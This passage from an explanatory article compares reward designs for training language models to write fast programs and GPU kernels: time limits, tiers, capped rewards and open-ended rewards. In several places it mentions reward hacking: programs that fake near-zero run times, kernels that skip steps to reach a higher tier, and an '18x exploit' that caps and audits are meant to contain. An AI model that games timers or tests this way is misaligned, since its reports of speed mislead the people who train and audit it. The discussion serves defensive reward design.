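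The stricter tests made slow programs rarer. With training inputs under 1,000 characters, 17.3% of programs for hard problems exceeded the time or memory limit, compared with 8.7% with all inputs. But the share of programs that crashed or gave a wrong answer rose from 37.5% to 49.0%, so the share of problems solved hardly changed. These figures are averages over three training runs, and the differences between the rewards were much larger than those between runs.

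A program that runs out of time may also contain a bug, so the trade-off could have been an artifact of how Zheng and colleagues labeled failures. To check, they gave the slow programs 100 times as long to run and had another model judge those that still didn't finish. They reclassified between 5% and 32% of the slow programs as incorrect, depending on the training setup, but the trade-off remained. On many hard problems, the model seems to have switched from a slow method it could write correctly to a faster one it couldn't.

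The size of the test inputs mattered more than their number. After training on a set with more tests but few large inputs, 28.9% of the programs for hard problems were slow, compared with 15.8% after training on the set with larger inputs. A designer who wants efficient algorithms should therefore add large inputs before adding more small ones.

Time limits have some advantages over a continuous reward. Timing noise affects the reward only for programs close to the limit, and a program that fakes a time of almost zero gets no more reward than one that just meets the limit. Time limits may also sacrifice little speed on contest problems, where the pass/fail reward that Chambon and colleagues tested did almost as well as their two speed rewards. However, an exploit can still increase the reward if legitimate programs often miss the limit.

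Once a program meets the limit, the reward no longer encourages further speed. Zheng and colleagues gained some further speed by adjusting the model's weights after training. They subtracted the weights of the model trained on loose tests from those of the model trained on strict tests, then added the difference to the strict model. On 141 problems that both the strict and adjusted models solved, the adjusted model's programs were 1.14× faster on average. On problems where the strict model's program took more than a second, they were 1.30× faster. Moving the weights too far in this direction led to more wrong answers and malformed programs.

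### The case for an open-ended reward

The case for an open-ended reward is strongest when the goal is a single record solution. A company that runs the same kernel billions of times a day benefits from one 5× kernel even if the model's other attempts are poor. If a model that usually writes a 4× kernel finds a 5× one, an open-ended reward trains it to produce the faster kernel more often. A reward capped at 3× scores both kernels the same, so training doesn't favor the faster one.

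Auditing is also easier in this setting because there is only one task. A reviewer can carefully work out its hardware limit and read every program that sets a new record. If the company discards the model afterwards, any habit of exploiting the timer won't carry over to other tasks. The reviewer still has to approve each record before it earns reward.

The evidence that training should focus on the best result is mixed. Kevin revises each kernel over several turns, and Baronio and colleagues tried two ways to reward a turn for the kernels that followed it. One used the sum of the later scores, which favors writing several good kernels, and the other used the highest later score, which favors a single very fast one. Both discounted scores further in the future. The sum worked best over eight turns with a steep discount, while the maximum did better with fewer turns and a mild discount. Neither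 version trained on a single task to set a record, so this evidence is only indirect.

A designer may be able to find exceptionally fast kernels without an open-ended training reward. Liu and colleagues trained their 14-billion-parameter model with the 3× cap. When they then gave it extra rounds of revision and kept the best version, the share of Level 2 kernels that reached 2× rose from 2.1% to 12.5%. This approach uses an open-ended score only to select among finished programs. An exploit can still be selected, but it can't change the model's weights, and a reviewer needs to check only the selected programs.

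### Which reward suits which purpose

Each type of reward makes sense under different conditions:

- A time limit suits a program with a known speed requirement, such as a service that must answer within 50 ms. It also suits problems where the main danger is a slow algorithm, provided that the tests include large inputs and the model can write the faster algorithm correctly.
- Tiers suit training on many tasks of unequal difficulty, when the goal is to beat an existing compiler as often as possible. The correctness tests need to be strict, because skipping a small step can be enough to move a kernel into the top tier.
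- A capped reward suits a designer who wants larger gains than tiers reward but can't audit every program. It works best if honest kernels regularly reach the cap and the trainer doesn't divide by the standard deviation.
- An open-ended reward suits the search for one exceptional program, if a reviewer checks every new record before it earns reward.

Using the same speedup cap for every task is convenient, but a 3× speedup may be physically impossible on one task and easy on another. The SOL-ExecBench score avoids this problem by measuring each task against its own hardware limit, though a trainer would have to cap the score at 1.

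Another option is to set each task's cap slightly above the best speedup that has passed an audit, and to raise it after each new record. If the best audited kernel runs at 4× and the cap is 5×, a legitimate 5× kernel gets one point more than the 4× kernel. An 18× exploit also gets one extra point, instead of the 14 it would get without a cap, and the audit can remove it before the cap is raised.
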